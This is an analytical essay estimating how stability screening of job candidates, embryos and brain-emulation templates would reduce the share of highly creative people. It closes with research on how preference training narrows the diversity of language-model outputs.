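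A rule against family history rejects many more people. If schizophrenia and bipolar disorder each affect 1 per cent of people at some point, and a typical candidate has five parents, siblings and children, the rule would exclude up to 10 per cent of the population, or somewhat less because cases cluster in families. If it excluded the full 10 per cent, and the odds ratio were 1.3, in the middle of the Swedish range for healthy parents and siblings, it would remove 12.6 per cent of creative workers. The screened group of 100,000 would include about 1,456 of them instead of 1,500, a loss of 3 per cent. If the rule excluded only 5 per cent, the loss would be 1.5 per cent.

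### Selecting on liability itself

Diagnoses and family histories sort people into two groups. An employer who could measure liability directly could choose any cut-off, including very strict ones. To see what these would cost, let creativity (C) and liability (L) both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

C = rL + √(1 − r²) × E

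where E stands for everything else that affects creativity. Selecting on liability changes average creativity by r times the change in average liability.

If an employer rejects the tenth of candidates with the highest liability, average liability among the rest is 0.195 standard deviations below the population average. With r = 0.1, average creativity falls by 0.1 × 0.195, or about 0.02 standard deviations. On a scale like IQ, where the standard deviation is 15, that is 0.3 points, which is too small to notice in an ordinary workforce.

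The loss is larger among the outstandingly creative. About 1.35 people in 1,000 are more than three standard deviations above average in creativity, and as a group they average 3.28 standard deviations above it. If creativity and liability correlate at 0.1, their liability averages 0.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 16.9 per cent of them fall in the tenth of the population with the highest liability. Rejecting that tenth leaves 83.1 per cent of these people in a pool 90 per cent of the original size, so their share of the pool falls by about 8 per cent (0.831 ÷ 0.9 = 0.92).

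The same calculation for other rules gives these results.

| Rule | Average liability of those admitted | Fall in average creativity (r = 0.1) | Fewer people per head above three standard deviations (r = 0.1) | The same (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the riskiest tenth | -0.20 | 0.02 | 8% | 18% |
| Keep the most stable half | -0.80 | 0.08 | 26% | 50% |
| Keep the most stable tenth | -1.75 | 0.18 | 47% | 76% |
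| Keep the most stable hundredth | -2.67 | 0.27 | 62% | 88% |

A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1 per cent of the differences in creativity between people, but it still leads to a loss of 62 per cent because of the shape of the bell curve. Lowering everyone's creativity by 0.27 standard deviations moves people below a given bar if they were less than 0.27 above it. Only about a fifth of the people above average are that close to the average, but about 60 per cent of those above three standard deviations are below 3.27. The loss therefore grows as the bar rises. Compared with an equal number of people from the whole population, the most stable hundredth has 21 per cent fewer above average, 50 per cent fewer above two standard deviations and 71 per cent fewer above four.

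Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues use the same property to explain how a small change can prevent a lot of illness (*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, 2021). About a third of people with an IQ below 70 score between 67.5 and 70. Raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points would hardly change the average, but it would bring that third up to 70 or above.

The Swedish sibling data provide a rough check on whether 0.1 is a realistic correlation. If schizophrenia has a heritability of 0.8 and affects 1 per cent of people, patients' healthy siblings should average about 0.9 standard deviations above normal in liability. In the first Swedish study, about 23 in 1,000 of these siblings had creative jobs, compared with 17 in 1,000 controls. On a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.125 standard deviations in whatever leads people into creative work. Dividing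 0.125 by 0.9 gives a correlation of about 0.14, and the smaller excess in the second study gives about 0.11. Both figures hold only if liability, rather than upbringing, accounts for the whole excess. Questionnaire studies found a similar correlation between creativity and positive schizotypy, and about 0.2 for artistic creativity. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore probably too high for most kinds of work.

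### When the employer also tests creativity

An employer who cares about new ideas would select for creativity as well as stability. Of 8 billion people, about 10.8 million are more than three standard deviations above average in creativity. If creativity and instability correlate at r = 0.1, about 5 per cent of these people are in the most stable tenth of the population, compared with 10 per cent if there were no correlation. That still leaves some 570,000 candidates for a firm that may need only one template. At r = 0.2 there are about 260,000. Even the most stable hundredth of the population contains about 41,000 at r = 0.1.

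The difficulty is finding that person. Suppose a firm has 10,000 candidates, all from the most stable tenth of the population, and can measure creativity perfectly. It has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one person more than three standard deviations above the mean in creativity, so the screen barely reduces its chance of finding such a person.

If the firm's test correlates with creativity at only 0.3 and the firm picks the highest scorer who passes the stability screen, that person has about a 1.7 per cent chance of being more than three standard deviations above the mean in creativity. Without the screen, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates would have about a 2.7 per cent chance. The screen therefore reduces the firm's chance by nearly 40 per cent, not much less than the 47 per cent reduction if the firm used no creativity test at all.

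A screen also shrinks the pool, which can matter more than the correlation between creativity and liability. If a firm has 10,000 applicants and a perfect measure of creativity, the most creative applicant will be, on average, 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the firm considers only the most stable 1,000, that figure falls to 3.05. Most of that drop would occur even if creativity and liability were unrelated, because the figure for 1,000 people chosen at random is only 3.24. If the firm recruits 100,000 applicants and considers the most stable 10,000, the figure rises to 3.66. A firm that can measure creativity well can therefore make up most of the loss by recruiting more people.

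### Cause, measurement and the shape of the link

The cause of the correlation does not change the size of the losses among existing adults, but it does affect how to interpret them. If the correlation comes from a taste for artistic careers, the table shows how many would-be artists the firm loses but does not measure any loss of inventive engineers.

The table's figures also hold only if the employer can measure liability exactly, which nobody can. With an imperfect measure, r must be multiplied by the correlation between the measure and liability. The best polygenic score for schizophrenia that Lencz and colleagues considered explains about 8 per cent of the variation in liability, so it correlates with liability at 0.28. If the score is linked to creativity only through liability, r falls from 0.1 to 0.028. Keeping only the 1 per cent of people with the lowest scores would then leave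 22 per cent fewer outstandingly creative people per head, instead of 62 per cent fewer. Rejecting the 10 per cent with the highest scores would leave 2 per cent fewer.

Better measurement could reduce the loss of creative ability, because the employer could use a looser cut-off. In the liability model, everyone who develops an illness with a lifetime risk of 1 per cent belongs to the riskiest hundredth. An employer who knew each person's liability could avoid every case by rejecting only that hundredth, and the number of outstandingly creative people per head would fall by about 1 per cent. Today's scores don't allow this. *Polygenic scores in psychiatric research and clinical practice* puts the lifetime risk of schizophrenia at 4 to 6 per cent for people in the top hundredth of scores. Rejecting them would exclude about 95 healthy people for every five future patients, and would miss about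 95 per cent of all cases. To avoid most cases, the employer would have to reject many more people.

If the relationship is an inverted U, mild screens lower average creativity even less than the figures in the table, and extreme ones lower it considerably more. With an illustrative curve in which creativity peaks at 1.4 standard deviations of liability (b = 0.14 and c = 0.05), rejecting the riskiest tenth lowers average creativity by 0.015 standard deviations. This is about half the drop for a straight line with the same b, because some of the people rejected are past the peak. Keeping only the most stable hundredth lowers it by 0.68, compared with 0.37 for the straight line. But researchers have hardly studied the people with the very lowest liability, so the 0.68 figure is only an extrapolation.

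Even the sign of the correlation between liability and creativity is uncertain. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small positive correlation (0.14) between creativity and well-being. If people with low liability were more creative, a stability screen would raise the proportion of outstandingly creative people. At r = -0.1, they would be 2.2 times as common in the most stable 1% as in the population. However, well-being is not the same as low liability. A patient's healthy sibling can be happy despite high liability, and the register studies found more creative work among such siblings.

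### Healthier on average, less healthy at the top

The estimates of r come mostly from students, volunteers and people with certain jobs, while the table applies them to about one person in 740. A critic writing for Oxford University Press (2015) objects that studies based on occupations, clubs and courses count anyone who copies photographs or enrols in a writing class as creative, and that such people are not creative in the way Henri Matisse was. This is a fair objection to using one correlation for the whole range, but it doesn't show whether the correlation at the top is higher or lower.

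The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argues that creators could be mentally healthier on average than other people, even though the most creative are at higher risk of mental illness than other creators. He calls this the mad-genius paradox. Both can be true because a few people produce a large share of all creative work. Under Lotka's law, the number of people who produce n works is proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 people with one work there are 25 with two, about 11 with three and only one with ten.

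Simonton (2014), in *Can creative productivity be both positively and negatively correlated with psychopathology?*, gives an invented example in which the risk of mental illness is zero for people with one work and rises by 10 percentage points with each further work, reaching 90 per cent for the person with ten. People with no works have a risk of 46 per cent in the example, a figure based on a national survey. Nearly two thirds of the creators have only one work, so their average risk is 9 per cent.

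A rule against mental illness would remove these people and their works:

| Works per person | Creators | Share who are ill | Works lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 10% | 5 |
| 3 to 5 | 21.4 | 20–40% | 22.2 |
| 6 to 10 | 8.6 | 50–90% | 43.5 |
| All | 155 | 9% | 70.7 of 292.9 |

The rule removes 9 per cent of the creators but 24 per cent of the works. It also removes 46 per cent of the uncreative people, so the remaining pool has more creators per head than before and about 40 per cent more works per head. People with up to five works become more common in this pool, but people with ten works become 81 per cent rarer. An employer who hires thousands would gain from the rule, but one who wants the single most productive person would probably screen that person out.

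Simonton chose the numbers to show that the two claims are compatible, and they are not evidence for either. The 46 per cent covers all mental disorders, most of them much milder than psychosis. There is some evidence for the second claim. Psychiatric Times describes older studies in which highly creative people scored above normal on several scales of psychological disturbance. Scores tended to rise with creativity and to be higher in artists than in scientists. Simonton's historical research found a rising pattern in literature and the visual arts, and nearly the same pattern in philosophy.

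Simonton offers two explanations for the higher risk of mental illness among the most eminent creators. The traits that outstanding work requires, such as a weak mental filter, might make people vulnerable, or a prolific career might harm them by exposing them to criticism and hostility. He notes that the link appears most often in fields where experts disagree about quality, such as the expressive arts, which fits the second explanation. If fame or neglect makes artists ill, an employer who tests for vulnerability to illness before their careers begin would not reject them for it, but a rule excluding established artists who have a diagnosis would.

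### Choosing between embryos

Some parents already apply a stability screen to their future children. Parents using IVF can have each embryo's DNA tested before choosing one. *Polygenic embryo screening*, which companies have sold since 2019, gives each embryo a polygenic score for a disease. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that the American company Orchid offers it for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. NPR's *Can doctors test embryos for autism?* (2026) also lists bipolar disorder among the conditions on offer. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that another company, Nucleus Genomics, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including intelligence.

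The law on polygenic embryo selection varies by country. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for specific single-gene conditions and abnormal chromosomes, according to the charity Progress Educational Trust. Live Science (2026) reports that Germany and France have also banned polygenic selection, though loopholes remain. There is demand for it among people with mental illness, the group a stability screen concerns most. They often name the fear of passing on their illness as a key factor in planning a family, according to *Patient Perspectives on Psychiatric Polygenic Risk Scores in Reproductive Decision-Making* (2026).

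As with adults, the effect of screening embryos depends on the selection rule. Lencz and colleagues found that discarding only embryos in the top 2 per cent of risk scores and picking at random from the rest reduces the risk of disease by less than a tenth with the scores available at the time, because most future patients do not have extreme scores. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would cut the risk of schizophrenia by 52 per cent, from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

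Choosing the embryo with the lowest score out of five would lower liability by only about 0.23 standard deviations on average. The variance of scores among one couple's embryos is half that among unrelated people. If the score explains 8 per cent of the variation in liability, one standard deviation of the score among the embryos therefore corresponds to √(0.08 ÷ 2), or 0.2, standard deviations of liability. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the family's mean, and 1.16 × 0.2 is about 0.23.

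If r is 0.1 and the link is entirely genetic, the child's expected creativity falls by 0.023 standard deviations. The chance that the child will be more than three standard deviations above average in creativity falls from 1.35 to 1.25 in 1,000. Among 10,000 such births, there would be about 50 fewer cases of schizophrenia and one fewer person that creative, a trade few parents would refuse for the sake of creativity.

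Screening would reduce both illness and creative ability less in real couples than in the ideal case. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) show in *PEStimate* that earlier estimates of the reduction in risk were too high because they assumed that every chosen embryo would be born. Many fail to implant or end in miscarriage, and the couple then has to use another. For a couple in which one partner has schizophrenia, with an average of four usable embryos and a 50 per cent chance of birth from each, screening lowers the child's risk from 7.95 to 6.43 per cent. About 66 such couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. The expected shift in liability is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the creative loss would be less than half as large as with five embryos that were all certain to be born.

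Even those figures may be optimistic, because the score has to distinguish between siblings, and scores for behaviour often do this less well than they distinguish between strangers. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says that a rival, Genomic Prediction, still sold schizophrenia screening in 2025 although its own published data on siblings showed no significant benefit. Herasight has a commercial interest in saying this, but comparing siblings is the right way to check.

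Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) reports that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Part of the dispute is about side effects on other traits. In 2022, 18 members of the International Society of Psychiatric Genetics warned that choosing embryos with low scores for bipolar disorder "could result in reduced creativity in offspring" (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *Embryo screening for mental illness questioned*, 2022). Herasight responds to such worries by saying that harmful trade-offs are rare. As an example, the company says that parents who pick the embryo least prone to schizophrenia will usually get one that is also less prone to bipolar disorder and severe depression (SynBioBeta, *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

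These positions conflict less than they seem to. Herasight's claim is about diseases, and most diseases do tend to occur together. Lencz and colleagues also found that negative genetic correlations between diseases are uncommon and typically about -0.1. At that correlation, choosing among five embryos to reduce the risk of one disease would raise the risk of the other by about 6 per cent in relative terms. Creativity is not a disease, so a company can check every disease it tests for and still miss a loss of creativity.

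The psychiatric geneticists are probably right that selecting against bipolar disorder would reduce creativity, but the reduction would be tiny. Kim's British study found a genetic correlation of 0.12 between type I bipolar disorder and creative work, and common variants explained 8.6 per cent of the variation in creative work. If common variants also explain about 20 per cent of the variation in liability to bipolar disorder, selecting on them to lower liability by one standard deviation would lower creativity by 0.12 × √(0.086 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.08 standard deviations. If the genetic score for bipolar disorder were as accurate as the one for schizophrenia, choosing among five embryos would lower creativity by about 0.02 standard deviations. The same study found no significant genetic correlation between schizophrenia and creative work, so selecting against schizophrenia might not reduce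 creativity at all outside the arts.

The cause of the link between risk and creative work matters much more when choosing embryos than when hiring adults. If the link comes from upbringing, choosing a low-risk embryo would leave the child's creativity unchanged, because all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home with the same parents. An employer who chose low-risk adults would still lose creative people.

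Geneticists use the term *pleiotropy* when one gene affects several traits. *Reasons and Reproduction* considers a couple with two embryos that differ only in that one has a disposition to both creativity and bipolar disorder. It suggests that choosing between embryos may be morally better in such cases than editing genes. If avoiding harm matters more than conferring an equal benefit, there is a presumption against inserting a gene that brings both harm and benefit. A couple who choose the embryo with the disposition do not add a risk of bipolar disorder to a child who would otherwise have been free of it.

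Each couple's choice affects one child, so the effect on a whole society would build up slowly. If r were 0.1, the link were entirely genetic, and a tenth of all births came from choosing the embryo with the lowest predicted risk of schizophrenia out of five, that generation would have about 0.7 per cent fewer people more than three standard deviations above the mean in creativity.

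## Choosing which minds to emulate

A firm that chooses a person to emulate may determine the temperament of a billion workers, whereas a couple who choose an embryo determine the genes of one child. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects billions and perhaps trillions of emulations, most of them copies of the thousand humans best suited to the work. With a trillion emulations, each of those people would have about a billion copies.

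Hanson expects firms to select for productivity, so he predicts that emulations will be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and non-neurotic, as productive people tend to be. Selecting such people would lower liability to mental illness even if firms didn't screen for it. Medical Xpress' *Late teen emotional stability inversely tied to mental illness* (2017) describes research in which emotionally stable teenagers had lower rates of all the serious mental illnesses studied.

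Selecting for productivity need not reduce creativity. If firms chose the thousand most productive people out of eight billion, and productivity correlated with creativity at only 0.1, those people would average about half a standard deviation above the population average in creativity. The danger is that firms will measure productivity in a way that leaves out new ideas.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that firms would gain a lot from workers who don't mind being deleted once a task is done. The best candidates would therefore be productive people whose values and views about personal identity let them accept deletion, a criterion no employer uses today. Someone who thinks of a copy's deletion as like forgetting an afternoon would be a better candidate than someone who thinks of it as death.

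Both writers say little about mental illness. Hanson suggests that firms may replace a depressed emulation with a version saved before the depression began. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he also suggests that emulations might plead temporary mental illness to get out of things, since they never catch colds. Shulman's paper never mentions schizotypy, bipolar disorder or creativity, and Hanson mentions neither schizotypy nor bipolar disorder in his introduction or his summaries of the chapters on labour, efficiency and careers. We can therefore only infer what emulation would mean for people with a high liability, using these scenarios and research on living people.

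### Docile or driven

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks Hanson is wrong about the temperament firms will choose. In Econlib (2016), he predicts that firms will "pre-select robot-like humans to emulate". His longer review for Econlib describes them as humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he argues that owners make more money from docile slaves, whom they don't have to frighten into obedience.

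Hanson says in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he adds that threats of pain seem to work only for routine, physical labour, and that creative work or work requiring initiative mostly needs other motives. Caplan replies that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they quickly built a bomb in fear of their lives.

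The Soviet example shows that fear can make gifted people work hard, but not that docile people are gifted. It is also a poor test of originality, because the first Soviet bomb followed an American design. Hanson has the stronger argument for any job that needs new ideas, though Caplan may well be right about bookkeeping.

The dispute matters here because ambition may drive some of the creative work of people prone to mania. Hanson compares his thousand templates to billionaires and heads of state, who are presumably ambitious. Caplan's humble servants would not be, so a firm that followed his advice could lose that creative work without considering psychiatric risk at all. Docility is also a poor guide to psychiatric risk, since a quiet, withdrawn person with high negative schizotypy might seem ideal to a firm looking for docile workers.

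Caplan also asks whether a thousand originals would make innovators too alike. Hanson wrote that he had "no idea" what Caplan was thinking. Yet Hanson had made a related point in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, warning that an economy of brief copies of one central mind could suffer "greatly reduced innovation". Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. He also suspected that pushing minds towards extreme team loyalty would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

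Varied experience gives copies different knowledge, which is probably enough for the small improvements that people make on the job. It does less to change the habits of thought that the original had when scanned. If one person in a hundred has some useful way of thinking, a thousand people picked at random would include about ten who have it. If selection made it ten times rarer, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of the thousand had it.

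### Waiting to see who falls ill

Take an invented candidate, Clara, a 45-year-old designer with a strong creative record. Her brother has bipolar disorder, but she has always been well.

An employer asks about relatives to predict whether a candidate will become ill, but if Clara is still well at 45, much of her risk has already passed. If her lifetime risk was 4.4 per cent, the Danish figure for a patient's child, and nine tenths of cases appear by 45, her remaining risk is 0.44 ÷ 96.04, or about 0.5 per cent. That is roughly the share of all people who have the disorder. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, so firms could rely on a long record of good health and ignore family history. This weakens the hazard, which assumes that the screen measures liability, because most people with a high liability stay well and would pass.

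This has two limits. Hanson thinks the most productive emulations will have between 50 years and a few centuries of subjective experience, and nobody has observed a human mind for two hundred years. He also expects later scans to be of young people, who learn better, but good health at 19 is weak evidence that someone will stay well. Promising students may even be at higher risk. *High achievers more likely to be bipolar* (Edwards, 2010) reports on a study of more than 700,000 people in which those with the highest school grades were almost four times as likely to develop bipolar disorder as those with average grades. If the risk at average grades were 1 in 200, about 98 of every 100 top students would still never develop it, but a cautious firm might screen all of them by family history.

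The typical emulation in Hanson's scenario runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so a firm could instead run copies of the student through twenty years of life in about a week. If the copies stayed well, the firm could put the 19-year-old version to work. This relies on the emulation reproducing whatever makes illness appear in early adulthood, including the way a young brain matures. A model of the brain as it was on the day of the scan might not reproduce this.

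### Saved moods

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) how a firm could give an emulated surgeon one good night's sleep, save that state, and start a fresh copy from it for every operation, so that the surgeon would never need to sleep again. Shulman expects that working from a state of peak productivity could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

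A firm could also apply this to elated moods, though neither of them does. Hypomanic people list synonyms and form word associations faster than control groups, according to Medical Xpress (2012). A firm could scan Clara's brother on a good hypomanic morning and have copies from that scan do all their work in that mood, with none lasting long enough to reach the depression that usually follows. A copy saved in an even mood could then pick out the good ideas, since elation doesn't make people better at that.

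How much creativity a firm loses by rejecting everyone with a bipolar liability depends on whether the creative benefit comes from mood or from lasting traits, such as a way of thinking, drive or ambition. If it comes only from mood, the firm loses little, because it can save a copy of anyone on an unusually lively day. If it comes from lasting traits, saving a mood won't supply them to someone who lacks them. In both cases, the firm has less reason to fear mood episodes than it would with human employees.

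The method suits short tasks. A novel or a research programme takes months, and the worker's mood will change in that time. Shulman suggests saving a new state once the worker has learned what the job requires, but by then the good mood may have passed. Going back to a state from before a depression also erases everything the emulation has learned since. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy every five minutes of experienced time, so the firm could at least choose the moment precisely.

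Returning a mind to an earlier state is more like treatment than screening. That is encouraging because, according to Jamison in Scientific American's *Madness Redefined at the World Science Festival*, three quarters of creative people with bipolar disorder who take lithium say they are as creative as before.

A firm could also damage creativity after choosing its templates well. Alexander fears that employers will give every emulation the equivalent of a strong stimulant, leaving workers unable to let their minds drift. If creative achievers do have leaky attention, the stimulant might make Clara's copies less creative, as a strict screen would have made the whole workforce. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander undervalues people who are absorbed in their work. That addresses whether such workers would still be human, but not whether they would have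 ideas. The firm could test the effect on ideas by running the same mind with and without the stimulant and comparing the results.

### Short lives and long ones

Hanson expects that at any moment most emulations will be *spurs*, copies that do a task of an hour or so and then end or retire. A manic or depressive episode usually takes days or weeks to develop, so liability to these episodes hardly matters in a spur that starts from a healthy state. A firm that uses only such spurs has almost no reason to screen for it.

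But spurs also lose the chance to learn from their work. Some emulations have to run for years to master a field, carry a project through its dull stretches and remember what failed. These long-running emulations are the ones who might fall ill, and they are also likely to do most of the inventing. Short lives therefore reduce the risk of illness in routine work, but not in the work where new ideas matter most.

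Copying also concentrates the risk, because every copy shares the template's vulnerability. The psychiatrist Nesse (2019) writes that this vulnerability depends overwhelmingly on genes. If a firm hires a thousand different people who each have a 1 per cent risk of an illness, it can expect about ten cases. If it makes a thousand copies of one such person, it will probably have none, but there is a small chance that it picked the wrong person and will have hundreds.

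The expected number of cases is much the same, but the firm could plan for ten and might not survive hundreds. This makes the hazard worse, because the firm then has reason to screen far more strictly than it would for human staff, and the loss of creative people becomes large only when selection is strict. The firm could take less drastic precautions, such as using ten templates instead of one, or keeping one copy a few years ahead of the others in experience. Hanson notes that emulations will learn from older copies in the same job what to expect. An older copy that became manic would be a useful warning.

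### Testing the work itself

A firm can watch a candidate work before it commits to them, and this change weakens the hazard most. Shulman imagines subjecting thousands or millions of copies to different training methods, building the next generation from those that perform best and deleting the rest. A firm could use the same method to measure creativity.

Suppose success on one creative task correlates with a person's real ability at only 0.3, because so much depends on luck. If the luck is independent each time, the average of ten tasks correlates with ability at 0.71 and the average of a hundred at 0.95. No human applicant could take a hundred serious tests from the same fresh start, but a hundred copies of an emulation could do it in an afternoon. With tests this accurate, a firm could make up most of the loss from screening by selecting from a large enough pool, so the premise that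 nothing else in the selection restores what the screen removes may not hold.

Repeating the tests averages out luck but doesn't correct the judges' biases. If the judges prefer familiar ideas, the results of a hundred tests will still reflect that preference. Some ideas also take decades to prove their worth, and running an emulated designer faster doesn't shorten the time customers need to recognize a good design.

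Training gives firms a reason to want some unpredictability too. Hanson expects them to prefer steady output from workers but varied results from trainees, because they can copy the best trainee and discard the others. Suppose copies of a steady template finish training with an average skill of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while copies of an erratic one average 95 with a standard deviation of 20. The best of a hundred steady trainees will score about 125 and the best of a hundred erratic ones about 145, so the firm should choose the erratic template if the skill lasts.

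### Three screens for one candidate

The table shows how Clara would fare under three kinds of stability screen.

| Screen | What the firm examines | Result for Clara | What the firm learns about her ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Her own medical record | Accepted | Nothing |
| Family or genetic risk | Her brother's illness, or a score from her DNA | Rejected on family history; uncertain on the score | Nothing |
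| Behaviour in trial runs | How her copies work and whether they stay well | Accepted if they stay well | How good they are |

The family rule is the worst of the three for creativity. It rejects the healthy sister even though most of her risk has passed at her age, and creative work was more common among healthy siblings like her in the register studies. A polygenic score might accept or reject her, because today's scores capture only a small part of the liability. The diagnostic rule accepts her, but it would also accept someone whose hypomania no doctor had noticed, and it would reject her brother however well he had responded to treatment.

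Trial runs are the best of the three, though they can't prove that she is safe. If 300 copies each worked for a year and none had an episode, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent a year, which would mean 10,000 episodes a year among a million long-running copies. If 3,000 copies had no episodes, that upper limit would fall to 1,000. At a thousand times human speed, the larger trial would take about nine hours and use 0.3 per cent of the computing needed for a million copies to work for a year.

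Firms can only do trial runs after the scan. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans will destroy the brain, so firms would need volunteers who expected their copies to have a good life, or would have to kill people against their will. They could not scan ten thousand applicants to see who was best. They would have to shortlist candidates from paper records, and if they screened by family history, Clara would never reach the trial. A firm that wanted to keep people like her should shortlist on creative record and the candidate's own health, then assess risk in the trial runs.

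### Why a firm might choose stability anyway

Suppose one of Clara's copies becomes manic and signs a ruinous contract. By the end of the week, the firm knows how much it lost and who approved the template. A manager who wants to keep their job will therefore choose a duller designer, because nobody will record the products that designer never thought of or be blamed for missing them.

Some features of Hanson's scenario would add to this pressure. He expects all the copies of one person to form a *clan* that is legally liable for what its members do, so one reckless copy could cost a billion others money. He also expects firms to care more about costs, relative to novelty, than they do now, and the economy to grow mainly by adding emulations, which makes innovation less important than it is today, though he thinks it "still matters greatly". And if rivals can quickly imitate a new product,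 a firm that takes a risk on an inventive template keeps only part of the gain but pays the full cost of any breakdown.

Competition could also favor less stable minds. Shulman warns that if a change to the software made emulations more productive but more likely to go insane, firms that refused it might go out of business. The same reasoning applies to an erratic but brilliant template. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how soon the benefit appears. A change that doubled this month's output would spread regardless of its effect on the workers, while firms could easily pass over a template that might produce one great invention in thirty years.

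Most jobs don't need a great inventor, so a firm that wants a million bookkeepers loses little by copying the steadiest person it can find. The economy would lose more if every firm chose its researchers the same way. Since one inventor can be copied as often as needed, reserving a few dozen of the thousand templates for people chosen for their creative record would prevent much of that loss.

Emulations may be able to suffer, so profit is not the only consideration. Caplan doubts that they would be conscious, but says that if they are, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". An emulation that always wakes up elated might enjoy every hour, but it would be agreeing to its work in a mood known for bad judgement, so the firm ought to get consent from the original person while their mood is even. Copying a mind prone to depression is harder to defend. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, a million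 long-running copies would go through 20,000 depressions a year, and restoring earlier versions afterwards would not undo their suffering. Even measuring the risk in trial runs would mean letting some copies fall ill.

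## Training AI systems to be predictable, and the range of their ideas

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to behave predictably, and this training could also narrow the range of ideas the models produce. Language models have no relatives, genes or liability to psychosis or mania, so the register and genetic studies have no direct bearing on them. But researchers can test for this narrowing more directly in models than in people by comparing a model before and after each stage of its training.

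### How training can concentrate a model's answers

Developers usually train a language model in stages.

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models.
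3. In preference training, people rate or compare answers, and developers make the preferred kind more probable. Many use a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings, and add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.
4. Some developers then reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

*Mode collapse* is the result in which many prompts or samples yield nearly the same answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so a rating may reward typical wording as well as usefulness. Leaving out random noise, the researchers write the rating as

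r = u + α log p

where u is the answer's true usefulness, p is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best-rated model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p^γ × e^(u/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally useful, their probabilities after training depend only on p^γ, where p is the base model's probability for each answer. For example, if the base model gives three equally good metaphors probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and γ is 3, cubing and rescaling these gives 78, 17 and 5 per cent. If raters had no preference for typical text, γ would be 1 and the probabilities would not change.

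Zhang and colleagues tested for a preference for typical answers using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and α, their measure of this preference, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. But part of α may reflect real quality, because typical wording may be clearer and so make one of two equally correct answers more useful.

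Reward models can also favour one of two equally good answers by mistake. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched these ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Training magnifies such errors. With β at 0.1, mistakenly scoring one answer 0.2 higher than another multiplies the odds of the model giving it rather than the other by about seven.

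### How similar is too similar?

Counting different words is a poor way to measure the variety of ideas. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that after training, one model's stories scored higher for variety of wording (from 0.23 to 0.80) but lower for variety of meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20). To compare meanings, researchers convert each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the similarity of each pair of lists, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

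Jiang and colleagues used this method on more than 70 models. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests, of the kind people send to chatbots, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced identical mottos for a social media page.

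Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will score higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

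In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. The similarity between models is weaker evidence, because its average of 0.71 is about what one would expect from two models with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

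The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for one, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2 per cent in the answers they obtained from Jiang and colleagues. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how many people would make that comparison if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out through crowdsourcing, but suspected that most of the replies came from language models.

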